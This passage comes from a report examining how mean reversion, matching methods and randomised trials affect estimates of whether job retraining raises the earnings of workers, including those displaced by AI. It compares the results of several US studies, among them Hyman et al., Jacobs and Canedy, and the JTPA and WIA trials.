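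The gains among low-income participants are better evidence of mean reversion. Of these participants, 63% had positive outcomes, compared with 56% of the others, and their average wage score was twice as high. The higher score could easily come from the index's use of the inverse hyperbolic sine, which treats wage changes roughly as percentages, so the same gain counts for more when starting earnings are low. This is less likely to explain the difference in positive outcomes. The transformation doesn't turn a fall in earnings into a rise, so it can change the share of positive outcomes only by helping a wage gain outweigh a move into more routine work. Officials assess low income around the time of entry, so the group should include some people whose earnings had only recently dropped for a few months. Mean reversion probably explains part of the seven-point gap. In the larger sample, however,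 the gap is only four points, and age or the programme itself could account for some of it.

Outcomes differ most by age, but these differences are the weakest evidence of mean reversion. Outcomes were positive for 75% of participants aged 15 to 19, 65% of those aged 20 to 24, and 47% of those aged 60 to 64. A teenager who had a summer job before joining a programme and a full-time job afterwards isn't returning to a usual level of earnings. Ordinary pay growth among the young and larger lasting losses among older workers would produce the same pattern. Jacobs and Canedy attribute the decline with age partly to younger workers learning skills faster.

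Positive outcomes were more common in low-wage states such as Alabama (67%), Arkansas (65%) and Mississippi (63%) than in Massachusetts (47%) and New York (46%). But Puerto Rico, where wages are low, had the lowest share (38%), and Washington, DC, where wages are high, had the highest (74%). The index is available for only about 200 people in Washington, DC, and 0.1% of participants in Alabama. In the larger sample, the share is 48% in both Arkansas and New York, but it is still higher in Mississippi (53%) and Alabama (52%) than in Massachusetts (42%).

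Even a perfect pattern across states would be little evidence for or against mean reversion. A worker in Mississippi whose pay is low by national standards but normal for that worker has no temporary shortfall to recover from. Jacobs and Canedy argue that an ordinary entry-level job is a larger relative gain where wages are low. This holds only if participants' earnings before the programme were low compared with local entry-level pay, which a state's average wage doesn't show.

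In a statistical model that Jacobs and Canedy trained to predict positive outcomes, the participant's previous occupation was the best predictor. They suggest that workers from low-wage, routine jobs have more room to improve. Part of this result is automatic because the previous job's routine score enters the index directly. Someone in one of the most routine occupations can hardly move to a more routine one, so almost any change of occupation will raise that person's score. The predictors also don't include earlier earnings, so occupation may stand in for them. The model was right 72% of the time, compared with about 60% for always predicting a positive outcome.

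The employment results do not fit easily with the catch-up account. People who were unemployed at entry should have the largest temporary shortfalls, yet a smaller share of them had positive outcomes than of people with jobs (57% versus 61% in the smaller sample, and 47% versus 54% in the larger one). Their average wage score was higher than that of people with jobs in the smaller sample but lower in the larger one. One possible reason for the lower share of positive outcomes is that many of them were still out of work for part of the following year. Another is that the three-quarter average included pay from the job they had just lost, so their earnings before entry were not as low as their unemployment suggests.

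### Workers who had lost established jobs

The Dislocated Worker stream is the closest match to people who might lose jobs to AI. In that stream, 49% of participants had a positive outcome, compared with 66% in the Adult stream. The gap is smaller in the larger sample, at 45% against 54%. Most people in the Dislocated Worker stream receive no training, so its figures mainly reflect recovery after a layoff with some help in finding work.

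Catch-up seems to be weaker among displaced workers, at least by this measure. One likely reason is that more of their fall in earnings is lasting. Another is that, for most people in the stream, the three-quarter baseline probably includes some pay from their old job, since few had been out of work for as long as 27 weeks.

The claims processor from earlier in the report shows how much timing matters. Suppose her job, which paid $15,000 a quarter, ends suddenly on the last day of a quarter, and she earns nothing until after the programme, when she finds work at $10,500 a quarter.

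| When she enrols | Earlier average, jobless quarters recorded as zero | Change | Earlier average, jobless quarters left blank | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter after layoff | $15,000 | −$4,500 | $15,000 | −$4,500 |
| Second quarter | $10,000 | +$500 | $15,000 | −$4,500 |
| Third quarter | $5,000 | +$5,500 | $15,000 | −$4,500 |
| Fourth quarter | $0 | +$10,500 | None | Excluded |

The worker's old and new jobs are the same in every row. If she enrols at once, her baseline at entry is the same as before the layoff, and her outcome looks like a failure. If she waits and the state records zero earnings, she appears to be one of the programme's greatest successes. A programme that reached laid-off workers faster would therefore seem to perform worse, even if its services were equally good.

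People who enrolled after receiving notice but before losing their jobs provide a rough test of this explanation. Most would still have been earning their normal pay, so they should show little catch-up. Consistent with this, only 49% had positive outcomes, and their average wage score was 0.03, compared with 0.11 for people already unemployed. In the larger sample, though, the two groups have almost identical results. Workers with notice may also differ from those already unemployed in other ways, such as age or seniority.

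For displaced workers, a before-and-after comparison can therefore overstate or understate a programme's effect, and the 49% figure is consistent with both a programme that helped and one that had no effect.

### A matched comparison

Jacobs and Canedy also compared each trainee with a participant from the same programme year who did not train but had a similar estimated chance of receiving training, based on previous occupation and industry, location, age, earlier wages and other traits. They adapted this method from concurrent research that used the same federal records and found earnings gains for trainees.

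| Service | Matched pairs | Estimated effect on the index | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any formal training | 64,527 | −0.009 | −0.011 to −0.008 |
| Registered apprenticeship | 1,483 | +0.038 | +0.032 to +0.045 |

Trainees scored about 0.02 higher than other participants before matching and slightly lower after it. Jacobs and Canedy say the matched estimates "formally isolate and confirm" mean reversion. The result fits that explanation, since trainees' advantage disappeared once the comparison group had similar earnings before entry. But the matching also adjusted for age, occupation and location, so it would also have removed an advantage that came from youth or a favourable local economy.

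The estimate also does not show what happened to earnings, because it covers the whole index. Before matching, trainees' more routine jobs lowered their index by 0.015 relative to other participants. If that difference remained after matching, a total of −0.009 would imply a wage score 0.012 higher for trainees, or roughly 14% higher earnings on the scale from zero to $30,000 a quarter. If matching removed the difference, the same total would imply earnings about 18% lower. The small negative estimate is therefore compatible with a substantial wage gain or loss. Jacobs and Canedy could show which occurred by reporting the wage part separately.

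Matching on recent earnings can also introduce an error. Suppose a trainee and a non-trainee both averaged $3,000 a quarter before entry, but the trainee usually earns $3,500 and the non-trainee usually earns $8,000. Without any help, the non-trainee's earnings should rise much further, so a useful course could appear harmful. This is a realistic concern because trainees were three times as likely as other participants to have low incomes. An error in the opposite direction arises because trainees on long courses have more time between their "before" and "after" earnings, which gives any temporary shortfall longer to fade.

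The quality of the matches adds to the uncertainty. Trainees differed so much from other participants that Jacobs and Canedy had to reuse many non-trainees, and about 62% of the matches were repeats. Most measured traits were still fairly well balanced between the two groups after matching. The follow-up also lasts only a year, which may be too short for the benefits of a new occupation to appear.

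The apprenticeship estimate is more encouraging, but selection could explain much of it. An apprentice needs an employer to offer a paid job, and that employer may have noticed reliability or aptitude that the records don't show. Apprentices were younger than other participants, at 28 on average compared with 37, and more likely to have a job when they entered. Matching reduced these differences but left sizeable gaps in education and employment status. Jacobs and Canedy describe their matched estimates as "suggestive rather than definitive" and recommend experiments to measure the programmes' own effect.

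## Comparisons with similar workers who did not train

Jacobs and Canedy matched trainees with similar participants who did not train and found that training had a slightly negative effect. The August 2025 version of *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Benjamin Hyman, Benjamin Lahey, Karen Ni and Laura Pilossoph, used the same federal records and found a large gain. Trainees from occupations with high AI exposure earned about $1,470 a quarter more than matched people who got only job-search help. AI exposure is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. How much mean reversion either comparison removes depends on how the researchers matched the workers.

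### How matching works

Suppose the claims processor left her programme in 2022. To find her match, Hyman and colleagues would first discard everyone who left in another year, worked in a different broad occupational group, or came from an occupation in a different fifth of the AI exposure scale. They would then measure how much each remaining candidate differs from her in sex, age, race, education, programme stream, location, low-income status and a few other traits. Their measure, the Mahalanobis distance, divides each difference by the trait's standard deviation (its typical spread) and allows for traits that tend to go together. Without that allowance, the formula is

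Distance = √(sum of (difference ÷ standard deviation)²)

Ages in the sample have a standard deviation of about 11 years, so a candidate who is three years older than the claims processor but otherwise identical is at a distance of 0.27 from her. A candidate of her age who differs only in having a low income is at a distance of 2.0, so the older candidate becomes the match.

If the match got help with a job search and now earns $9,200 a quarter, while the claims processor earns $10,500, the estimated effect of the course is $1,300. The true effect is $500, because in the earlier example the claims processor would have earned $10,000 without the course. The extra $800 could come from the match's bad luck or from a difference between the two women that the records don't show. Luck averages out over thousands of pairs, but a difference that usually favours the trainee, such as stronger motivation,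 does not. Matching therefore depends on trainees and non-trainees with the same recorded traits having the same average earnings if neither group had trained.

### Trainees from AI-exposed occupations

Hyman and colleagues began with about 1.67 million training periods that ended between 2012 and 2023. Only 22% had complete occupation codes, and after further exclusions 108,215 remained with a match. The matches came from Wagner-Peyser, the general employment service. The table shows the average gain over the three quarters after leaving the programme, in 2010 dollars.

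| Trainees | Quarterly earnings before entry | Quarterly gain over matches |
|---|---|---|
| From more AI-exposed occupations | $10,949 | $1,466 |
| From less AI-exposed occupations | $9,680 | $1,945 |
| Aiming at more AI-exposed occupations | $11,530 | $1,039 |
| Aiming at less AI-exposed occupations | $9,340 | $2,272 |

These are not estimates for workers displaced by AI. Ni told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that people in the sample could have lost their jobs for any reason, such as the closure of a regional office. The most common previous jobs in the most exposed fifth of occupations were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. For the earlier years, the exposure score mostly reflects routine cognitive work that older software could also do.

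Hyman and colleagues report that trainees who aimed at AI-intensive work had a 29% lower return. That figure compares their return of $1,039 with $1,466, the average for everyone from a more exposed occupation. The two groups overlap, and the first also includes people from less exposed occupations. The gap is larger, at 54%, when they are compared with trainees who aimed at other work, whose return was $2,272. Neither figure shows how a given trainee's return would change with a different target, because people who chose AI-intensive targets already earned more and may have had less to gain.

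The paper's measure of "AI retrainability" should be interpreted with more caution. It is the share of trainees who did at least as well as their matches in both earnings and the AI intensity of their next job. That share was between 26% and 29% on the main exposure score. If training had no effect and the two outcomes were unrelated, a trainee would still do better than their match on both about a quarter of the time.

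In the August 2025 version, the gains in every group came mostly from the latest years, when employers were short of workers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate helps more when firms have to consider people they would normally pass over. A revised version extends the data to 2024. Its abstract puts the gain for workers from exposed occupations at about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–2024, while another version of the abstract gives $900 and $2,900. In both later abstracts, Hyman and colleagues report consistently high gains for workers from less exposed occupations and attribute the rise for exposed workers mainly to moves into less exposed work.

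Faster mean reversion in a strong labour market is unlikely to explain this rise. Both members of a pair left their programmes in the same year, so a boom that helped them equally would not change the gap between them. A boom could still widen the gap if employers particularly wanted people with new qualifications. The $3,000 would then be a real effect of training, but a poor guide to the effect of training during mass layoffs.

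### How much mean reversion the design leaves

Hyman and colleagues did not match on earnings, but trainees and their matches still had similar earnings before entry, which is the best evidence for the design.

| Quarters before entry | Trainees | Matches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $11,020 | $11,015 | +$5 |
| 2 | $11,139 | $11,312 | −$172 |
| 1 | $10,687 | $10,813 | −$126 |

The matches were not selected for having the same earnings as trainees in these quarters, so the agreement between the two groups is evidence that trainees were not recovering from a much deeper dip. The trainees' dip was also small, at roughly $450. However, their earnings may have fallen most steeply in the quarter they entered training, which the comparison leaves out.

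Hyman and colleagues also argue that caseworkers decide who may train, so selection is partly due to chance. This helps only if caseworkers' decisions are unrelated to how well applicants would do without training. If caseworkers approve the most determined applicants, their decisions make the comparison worse.

The main sample includes only people with earnings in all three quarters before entry and all three after leaving. This restriction removes many of the deepest earnings dips, but its weakness is that it also removes people who trained and then found no work. The authors report nearly identical gains when they include zero earnings. That is reassuring, but the check may have added few jobless people, because the sample also requires an occupation code in every quarter.

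A more serious concern is that trainees from exposed occupations had, on average, almost two more quarters to recover than their matches did. They stayed enrolled for an average of 5.05 quarters and their matches for 3.15, and the follow-up starts when each person leaves. Hyman and colleagues argue that longer enrolment makes their estimates too low because it delays the return to work. But they count earnings from exit, not entry, so the quarters spent in class don't reduce the estimated gain.

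The earnings model illustrates the size of this error. Suppose both groups have the same temporary shortfall at entry, and a share ρ of it persists from one quarter to the next. If ρ is 0.7, an average of 17% of the shortfall remains for the matched workers during the three follow-up quarters, compared with 8% for the trainees, and this difference looks like a gain from training.

| ρ | False gain if the shortfall is $3,000 | False gain if the shortfall is $6,000 |
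|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $70 | $140 |
| 0.7 | $250 | $490 |
| 0.9 | $320 | $630 |

Under these assumptions, extra recovery time could plausibly account for 5% to 43% of the $1,466, but it could not account for all of it. Even if everyone had lost $11,000 of quarterly earnings, the false gain would stay below $1,300 at any value of ρ. The error would also be smaller than the table shows if people in full-time courses put off looking for work, because their recovery would start late.

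Trainees from exposed occupations were also more likely than their matches to have jobs when they entered (30% compared with 20%). If each jobless person was $6,000 short, this gap would add about $100 to the false gain at a ρ of 0.7. The gap may matter more because it suggests that some trainees were employed people seeking a better job, while more of their matches needed any job they could get.

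These problems probably affect each estimate alone more than they affect the comparison between exposed and less exposed workers. Trainees from less exposed occupations had a similar enrolment gap, at 1.66 quarters, so subtracting one gain from the other should cancel much of the error.

### When matching on past earnings misleads

Matching trainees with non-trainees on their earnings before entry can still mislead because, as described above, the two may have different usual earnings. Suppose that, in the earnings model, two people both earn $5,000 in the quarter before a course that has no effect on earnings, but the trainee usually earns $7,000 and the match usually earns $9,000. With ρ at 0.7, the trainee earns $6,520 after four quarters and the match earns $8,040, so the course seems to have cost the trainee $1,520 a quarter.

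Writing U₁ for the trainee's usual earnings and U₀ for the match's, the estimate from such a pair is

β + (1 − ρᵏ)(U₁ − U₀)

where β is the programme effect and k is the number of quarters since the match. Just after the match the error is small, because the two people really do earn the same. It then grows towards the full difference in their usual earnings, so a longer follow-up makes it worse.

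Chabé-Ferret (2015), in *Analysis of the bias of Matching and Difference-in-Difference*, simulated this problem with realistic patterns of earnings. Matching generally gave too low an estimate of a programme's effect, and came closer to the truth as the number of past earnings figures increased. A simplified calculation shows why. If ups and downs in different quarters are unrelated, matching on average earnings over n quarters removes this share of the original gap in usual earnings between the groups:

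n × V ÷ (n × V + W)

V is the variance of usual earnings among the people in each group, and W is the variance of one person's earnings from quarter to quarter. If the two are equal, using earnings from one quarter removes 50% of the gap, using three quarters removes 75% and using twelve removes 92%. Setbacks often last several quarters, so in practice extra quarters help less than this.

Matching workers on past earnings before applying difference-in-differences can bias the estimate, even though subtraction removes permanent gaps and matching is meant to remove temporary ones. In *Should We Combine Difference In Differences with Conditioning on Pre-Treatment Outcomes?*, Chabé-Ferret (2017) showed that the combination is biased in a model where people enter training for both lasting and temporary reasons and temporary setbacks persist. It can also bias a difference-in-differences estimate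 that was correct without matching. *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (2022) finds that matching on an earlier outcome creates bias if the two groups were already on parallel trends, though it can reduce bias if they were not. In the tests in *Constructing a More Closely Matched Control Group in a Difference-in-Differences Analysis* (2020), matching on earlier outcomes was worse than not matching.

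Comparisons with real trials are more mixed. *Matching ≤ Hybrid ≤ Difference in Differences* (2024) notes that matching on past earnings came close to the results of the trial that LaLonde had used to test other methods. But in *Matching vs Differencing when Estimating Treatment Effects with Panel Data*, Chabé-Ferret (2012) re-examined two comparisons with trials and found that matching on past wages did worse than difference-in-differences using "before" and "after" quarters equally far from entry. Evaluations should therefore use many quarters of past earnings and report both methods. The federal records used by Hyman and by Jacobs hold at most three quarters of past earnings, which is probably too few.

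### The Adult and Dislocated Worker streams

Andersson, Holzer and colleagues (2024) had far longer earnings histories in *Does Federally Funded Job Training Work?*. They studied more than 76,000 people who registered for WIA services in two unnamed states between 1999 and 2005, with earnings for the twelve quarters before registration and the twelve after. They compared people who trained with people who got only other WIA services, such as job-search help and case management.

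The earnings of those who did not train show how much people recovered without a course (in 2020 dollars).

| Participants without training | Six quarters before registration | Quarter of registration | Twelve quarters after | Rise since registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult stream, State A | $4,194 | $2,591 | $4,702 | $2,111 |
| Adult stream, State B | $3,033 | $1,463 | $3,596 | $2,133 |
| Dislocated Worker stream, State A | $9,198 | $4,634 | $7,205 | $2,571 |
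| Dislocated Worker stream, State B | $10,645 | $4,727 | $7,037 | $2,310 |

Earnings in both streams rose by between $2,100 and $2,600 a quarter after registration. People in the Adult stream ended up earning more than they had six quarters before registration, before the dip, while dislocated workers recovered to only 78% of their earnings at that point in State A and 66% in State B. Mean reversion was substantial in both streams, but the dislocated workers still had a large loss three years later.

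To estimate the effect of training, Andersson and colleagues gave more weight to non-trainees who resembled trainees in age, education, local office, earlier earnings, last employer and other traits. This serves the same purpose as pairing trainees with similar non-trainees.

| Effect of training on earnings | First quarter after registration | Eighth quarter | Twelfth quarter | Three-year total |
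|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult stream, State A | −$720 | +$330 | +$361 | +$725 |
| Adult stream, State B | −$829 | +$295 | +$536 | +$396 |
| Dislocated Worker stream, State A | −$1,132 | −$186 | −$156 | −$6,707 |
| Dislocated Worker stream, State B | −$1,517 | −$163 | +$443 | −$6,304 |

Trainees at first earned less than similar workers who did not train, because they were in class while the others were looking for work or had found it, an effect economists call "lock-in". Trainees in the Adult stream were earning more than the comparison group within about a year and a half, and after three years they had roughly made up their earlier losses. Dislocated workers who trained lost more than $6,000 in total over the same three years. By the end of that period, training was raising their earnings in State B, but the estimates for State A were still slightly negative, though too imprecise to rule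 out a small gain.

For the Adult stream, these effects are much smaller than the recovery people made without training. A trainee in State A earned $2,824 more a quarter after three years than at registration, but Andersson and colleagues attribute only $361 of that to the course. Using the quarter of registration as the baseline would have overstated the effect almost eightfold.

The researchers call the contrast between the streams a puzzle because nearly all the dislocated workers could have received services through the Adult stream. They suggest that the streams may differ in how caseworkers assign people, who chooses to train, the courses, or traits such as age. Part of the difference in the three-year totals arises because dislocated workers could earn more, so they gave up more earnings while in class.

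Bias from matching on past earnings doesn't seem to explain the contrast. Adding a third year of earnings history barely changed most of the estimates. Andersson and colleagues also tried difference-in-differences, comparing the third year before registration with the third year after. For dislocated workers, this raised the estimated effect in the final year from −$1,082 to −$109 in State A and from $980 to $1,280 in State B. These increases are consistent with Chabé-Ferret's finding that matching tends to give low estimates, but the gains in the Adult stream remained larger.

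Location made a much bigger difference. When the researchers accounted for which local office people had used, the estimated three-year effect for the Adult stream in State A rose from −$677 to +$749. Offices differ in how often they approve training and in the local jobs available, so comparing people across a state can mix the effect of training with that of location. Hyman and colleagues matched only on the approximate distance between states.

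The gain of $1,466 for Hyman's trainees, worth more than $1,700 in 2020 prices, is much larger than any estimate in Andersson and colleagues' study. The two studies start their follow-up at different points, but that doesn't explain the difference. Hyman's trainees were enrolled for about five quarters, so their follow-up covers roughly the sixth to eighth quarters after entry, when Andersson and colleagues' estimates range from −$481 to +$330. Stronger labour markets after 2020 may explain part of the gap, but the revised abstracts put the gain before 2020 at $900 to $1,000. The comparison groups may explain more. Andersson and colleagues think people already registered with WIA are a more natural comparison for its trainees than users of the general employment service, the group Hyman's matches came from.

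### College courses after a layoff

Most laid-off workers who retrain do so outside federal programmes. Leung and Pei followed Ohio workers who claimed unemployment insurance between 2004 and 2011. About 88,000 enrolled in public colleges and technical centres, while 27,000 retrained through the federal WIA programme. The main analysis covers 71,745 who started at a community college or technical centre within two years of the layoff.

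Everyone in Leung and Pei's comparison group had also lost a job, which removes the most obvious reason for the two groups' earnings to dip by different amounts. They also matched workers on detailed earnings histories, and the groups' average earnings were nearly the same over the five years before enrolment. Those who enrolled earned less than their matches for about two years, then at least $348 a quarter more in the third and fourth years, a gain of about 6%. For an early group with a longer follow-up, the gain had grown to 13% after ten years. The gain came mainly from people who found work in a new industry, particularly healthcare.

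The figure is a minimum because people enrolled at different times, on average almost a year after the layoff. Suppose one worker enrols three months after losing a job and a similar worker never does. The second may have stayed out of college because they got a job offer in the fourth month. A comparison group of people who never enrolled therefore contains too many who recovered quickly, which makes college look less useful. Leung and Pei tested this among people who had not yet enrolled and found that those who enrolled later were already earning less than those who never did.

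An earlier study, published in 2005 by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, is closer to the situation of someone who loses a long-held job to AI. It covered workers in Washington State who had lost long-held jobs in the early 1990s, some of whom went to community college. Leung and Pei report that a year of full-time study raised earnings by 9% to 13%, which they calculate is equivalent to 6% to 8% for the amount of study people actually did. The agreement with Ohio is encouraging but weak evidence, because the Washington estimates changed with the statistical model and the earnings of workers who enrolled were already following a different path from those of workers who did not.

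Ohio workers who trained through WIA, much like dislocated workers in State B, had large early losses and saw gains only after about ten quarters. A one-year follow-up would have made these courses look like failures. Hyman and colleagues found large gains within three quarters of leaving the program, but their trainees had entered it more than a year earlier.

### Two conclusions from the same federal records

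The conflict between Hyman's results and Jacobs and Canedy's comes from differences in what they measured and whom they compared.

| | Hyman and colleagues, August 2025 | Jacobs and Canedy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Quarterly earnings in dollars | Index, half earnings and half routine work |
| Matched trainees | 108,215 | 64,527 |
| Earnings needed for inclusion | All six quarters | At least one quarter before and one after |
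| Matched on earlier earnings | No | Yes |
| Years in which people left | 2012–2023 | 2017–2023 |
| Follow-up | Three quarters | Four quarters |

The most important difference between the two studies is probably the outcome they measure. A trainee who moves from a call centre to a better-paid job driving a truck earns more, but the index offsets part of that gain because the new job involves more routine manual work. Jacobs and Canedy's small negative estimate is therefore compatible with earnings about 14% higher for trainees. Hyman and colleagues found a gain of about 13% of earlier pay for workers from exposed occupations, so the two studies may not disagree about earnings.

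The samples also differ more than their common source would suggest. In 2010 dollars, Hyman's trainees earned around $10,000 a quarter before entry, while Jacobs and Canedy's figures imply about $2,600 a quarter for theirs in 2023. Requiring earnings in every quarter would raise the average, but the fourfold gap suggests that the teams also processed the records differently.

Matching on earlier earnings could also have lowered Jacobs and Canedy's estimate if the comparison workers usually earned more than the trainees. Hyman and colleagues avoided this risk but may have overstated the gain by giving trainees more time to recover.

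Jacobs and Canedy's shorter period gives more weight to the recent years in which Hyman and colleagues found the largest gains. The choice of years alone should therefore have raised Jacobs and Canedy's estimate rather than lowered it.

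## Trials and programmes where chance decided who got help

Unlike matching, a lottery can account for differences that nobody recorded, such as how hard each person was looking for work. If chance decides which applicants get a place on a course, the winners and losers will on average have the same motivation, usual earnings and recent setbacks. Both groups' earnings then recover, and the gap that opens between them shows what the course added.

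### Why random assignment removes mean reversion

Suppose a training centre holds a lottery among workers like the packer, who usually earn $8,000 a quarter but earn only $5,000 in the quarter they apply. A share ρ = 0.7 of this shortfall remains from one quarter to the next. The course raises earnings by $200 a quarter.

| | Lottery winners | Lottery losers |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings at entry | $5,000 | $5,000 |
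| Earnings four quarters later | $7,480 | $7,280 |
| Rise | $2,480 | $2,280 |

In the notation of the earnings model, the winners' earnings rise by β + (1 − ρᵏ)d and the losers' by (1 − ρᵏ)d. The difference is β, the programme effect. The losers had 92% of the winners' gain without taking the course. The difference between the groups would still measure the programme effect if the earnings model were wrong, because a lottery also balances lasting losses, ordinary pay growth and everything else that affects earnings.

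The balance is only approximate in any one trial. If quarterly earnings have a standard deviation of $5,000 and each group has 1,000 people, chance alone produces a typical difference (the standard error) of

$5,000 × √(2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ $224

The 95% confidence interval would then extend about $440 either side of the estimate, far too wide to detect a $200 effect. A trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $250 a quarter. Many training trials are much smaller, so a single statistically insignificant result is weak evidence that a programme failed.

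A trial also measures the effect of being offered a place, since some winners never turn up. If 60% of winners enrol and no losers do, an average gain of $200 across all winners means an average gain of about $333 for those who enrolled, provided the offer did nothing for those who declined it. If many losers find a course elsewhere, the trial shows only what this programme added to the alternatives.

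### The National JTPA Study

The trial Smith used to follow applicants' recovery was also a large test of training. The Department of Labor commissioned it in 1986 to measure the effects of services for disadvantaged adults and out-of-school young people in 16 local areas (*The National JTPA Study*, 1993). The experiment included 21,000 people (Bloom, Orr and colleagues, *The Benefits and Costs of JTPA Title II-A Programs*, 1997). According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the treatment group could enrol in JTPA training, while the control group had to wait 18 months. Control group members could still look for training elsewhere.

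The control group's earnings recovered from the dip within six months, and the programme added only modestly to that recovery. Education Week (1992) reported that over the first 18 months, adult women in the treatment group earned an average of $539 more than the control group, and adult men $550 more. Both differences come to about $90 a quarter.

An evaluator with only the participants' records would have credited the programme with the recovery as well as that $90. If the control group's earnings had risen by $500 a quarter between entry and follow-up, participants' earnings would have risen by about $590, and 85% of that gain would have happened without the programme. If the control group's earnings had risen by $1,000, the share would be 92%. The programme would account for half of the gain only if the control group's earnings had risen by $90.

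The average for the first 18 months includes time participants spent in class, so the later effect might have been larger. GAO's *Long Term Earnings and Employment Outcomes* used Social Security records to follow both groups for five years. Adults in the treatment group had significantly higher earnings or employment in some of the earlier years. By the fifth year, all four treatment groups (men, women, young men, and young women) were still slightly ahead, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Part of the advantage may have faded because control group members could enter JTPA training after 18 months.

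The JTPA trial is a poor guide to the prospects of experienced workers displaced by AI, because it covered the Act's programme for disadvantaged people and left out its separate programme for displaced workers. Random assignment gives a correct estimate of a course's effect only for people like those in the trial.

### The WIA Gold Standard Evaluation

A later trial did include displaced workers. The Department of Labor began it in 2008 to test WIA's Adult and Dislocated Worker programmes in a nationally representative set of local areas, according to Abt Associates' *How to Help More Americans Get Jobs and Earn More*. *The Wia Adult and Dislocated Work Programs* reports that the trial randomly assigned applicants to three groups and included follow-up surveys at 15 and 30 months.

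| Group | Basic services, such as vacancy listings | One-to-one help and job counselling | WIA money for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Yes | No | No |
| Core and intensive | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full WIA | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The difference between the first two groups shows the effect of access to personal help, and the difference between the last two shows what access to training money added.

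Kenneth Fortson and colleagues published the 30-month results in 2017. Access to personal help raised earnings, but adding access to WIA-funded training did not measurably raise them further. The full-WIA group and the group without WIA money for training ended up with similar earnings, so essentially all of any rise in the first group's earnings also occurred in the second. Anyone who had only compared the full-WIA group's earnings before and after the programme would have credited some of that rise to training.

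The courses may still have helped those who took them. Many people in the full-WIA group did not train, and some in the other groups found courses that WIA did not pay for. Suppose that 40% of one group trained and 30% of the other. A course worth $500 a quarter to each trainee would then raise the first group's average only $50 above the second's. Even the gain of $1,466 that Hyman and colleagues estimated from federal records would appear as a difference of about $147. The trial is therefore only weak evidence against their estimate, though it doesn't support it either.

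The follow-up may also have ended too early. In Ohio, workers who trained through WIA saw gains only after about ten quarters, or 30 months. The trial's finding about personal help may be its most useful for AI displacement, because such help is much cheaper than a course and doesn't keep anyone out of work for a year. However, that finding came from a labour market recovering from the 2008 recession, when jobs were gradually returning.

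### LaLonde's test of non-experimental methods

Trials are expensive, and Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* that fewer than 1% of roughly 5,000 US job training programmes have had one. It therefore matters a great deal whether other methods can come close to a trial's results. Robert LaLonde devised the standard test of this in 1986.

LaLonde started from the National Supported Work Demonstration, a mid-1970s trial that gave temporary jobs with close support to people who had great difficulty finding work, including former prisoners, former drug users and women who had long received welfare. He knew the programme's effect from the trial, so he replaced the control group with comparison groups from national surveys and applied the methods economists used when they had no trial.

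In the trial, the programme raised men's 1978 earnings by $886 (in 1982 prices). A simple comparison with men from one national survey suggested a loss of $15,578, and the same comparison using another survey suggested a loss of $8,870. Most of the men in the surveys had steady jobs, so these apparent losses reflect who was in the programme rather than its effect. The usual statistical adjustments removed much of the error, but the estimates still varied widely with the comparison group and the model.

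Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1999. They used a subset of the men whose earnings were known for both one and two years before the programme, and compared each man with survey members who had a similar estimated chance of taking part. Their main estimates ranged from roughly $1,500 to $1,800, close to the trial's estimate of $1,794 for that subset. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd then showed that this success depended heavily on which men were in the subset, as the same methods did much worse on LaLonde's original sample.

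The trial's data also show how much of the participants' before-and-after gain the control group shared.

| Average annual earnings, 1982 prices | LaLonde's sample of men | Dehejia and Wahba's subset |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, 1975 | $3,066 | $1,532 |
| Participants, 1978 | $5,976 | $6,349 |
| Participants' rise | $2,910 | $4,817 |
| Control group, 1975 | $3,027 | $1,267 |
| Control group, 1978 | $5,090 | $4,555 |
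| Control group's rise | $2,063 | $3,288 |
| Control group's rise as a share of participants' | 71% | 68% |

In both samples, about 70% of the participants' gain would have happened without the programme. Mean reversion explains only part of that. Men in the subset's control group had earned $2,107 in 1974, before their earnings fell to $1,267. A return to the 1974 level would have added $840, about a quarter of the rise that followed. The rest may have come from a recovering economy, ordinary pay growth among men whose average age was about 25, or 1974 having been a bad year for many of them. Comparing participants with the control group removes all of these effects, whatever their size.

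### A new test with tax records

Chetty and colleagues argue that earlier tests failed partly because the data were poor. One of LaLonde's survey samples included 15,992 adults from across the country, which leaves few close matches for a young man from a particular city with a particular job history. Chetty and colleagues instead used tax records for 327 million adults between 1999 and 2025, linked to records of 105,216 people in training programmes.

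Their method has two parts. A machine learning model learns from non-participants how later earnings depend on work history, industry, neighbourhood and other traits, and then predicts what each participant would have earned without the programme. A second model estimates each person's chance of taking part, which shows which non-participants most resemble participants. The estimated effect is

(average prediction error for participants) − (average prediction error for similar non-participants)

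where the prediction error is actual earnings minus predicted earnings. Suppose that participants earn $400 a quarter more than the model predicts, but that non-participants who closely resemble them also earn $150 more than it predicts. The model is probably too pessimistic about people of this kind, so the estimated effect is $250.

Chetty and colleagues compared such estimates with the results of 37 trials conducted between 2000 and 2019, which covered 24 training and employment programmes. They used the trials to measure how large their method's errors tend to be, rather than assuming it was unbiased, so that estimates for programmes without a trial can include a realistic margin of error. The typical error was comparable to that of the trials themselves and 60% smaller than with the simpler models earlier researchers used.

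This is the best evidence so far that detailed earnings histories can deal with most of the mean reversion in ordinary training programmes. It also strengthens the case for using more than the three quarters of past earnings in the WIA records. (Chetty leads an organisation that uses the method to invest in training programmes, so he has an interest in its success.)

For workers displaced by AI, the method may be less accurate than these tests imply. Its margins of error come from past programmes, including job clubs for welfare recipients and subsidised work. A model trained on earlier years would also predict that a laid-off translator will recover about as well as similar people did before. If AI has lowered translators' pay generally, that prediction will be too high unless the training data also includes translators who lost their jobs at the same time and did not retrain. A trial doesn't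 have this problem, because its control group looks for work in the same labour market as the trainees.

### Fifty-six trials combined

David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at the AI company Anthropic, combined the results of 56 randomised US studies of retraining in a review that Anthropic published in August 2026. On average, the offer of a training place raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year. Each offer cost about $13,000. The government recovered more than half of its spending through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly broke even overall.

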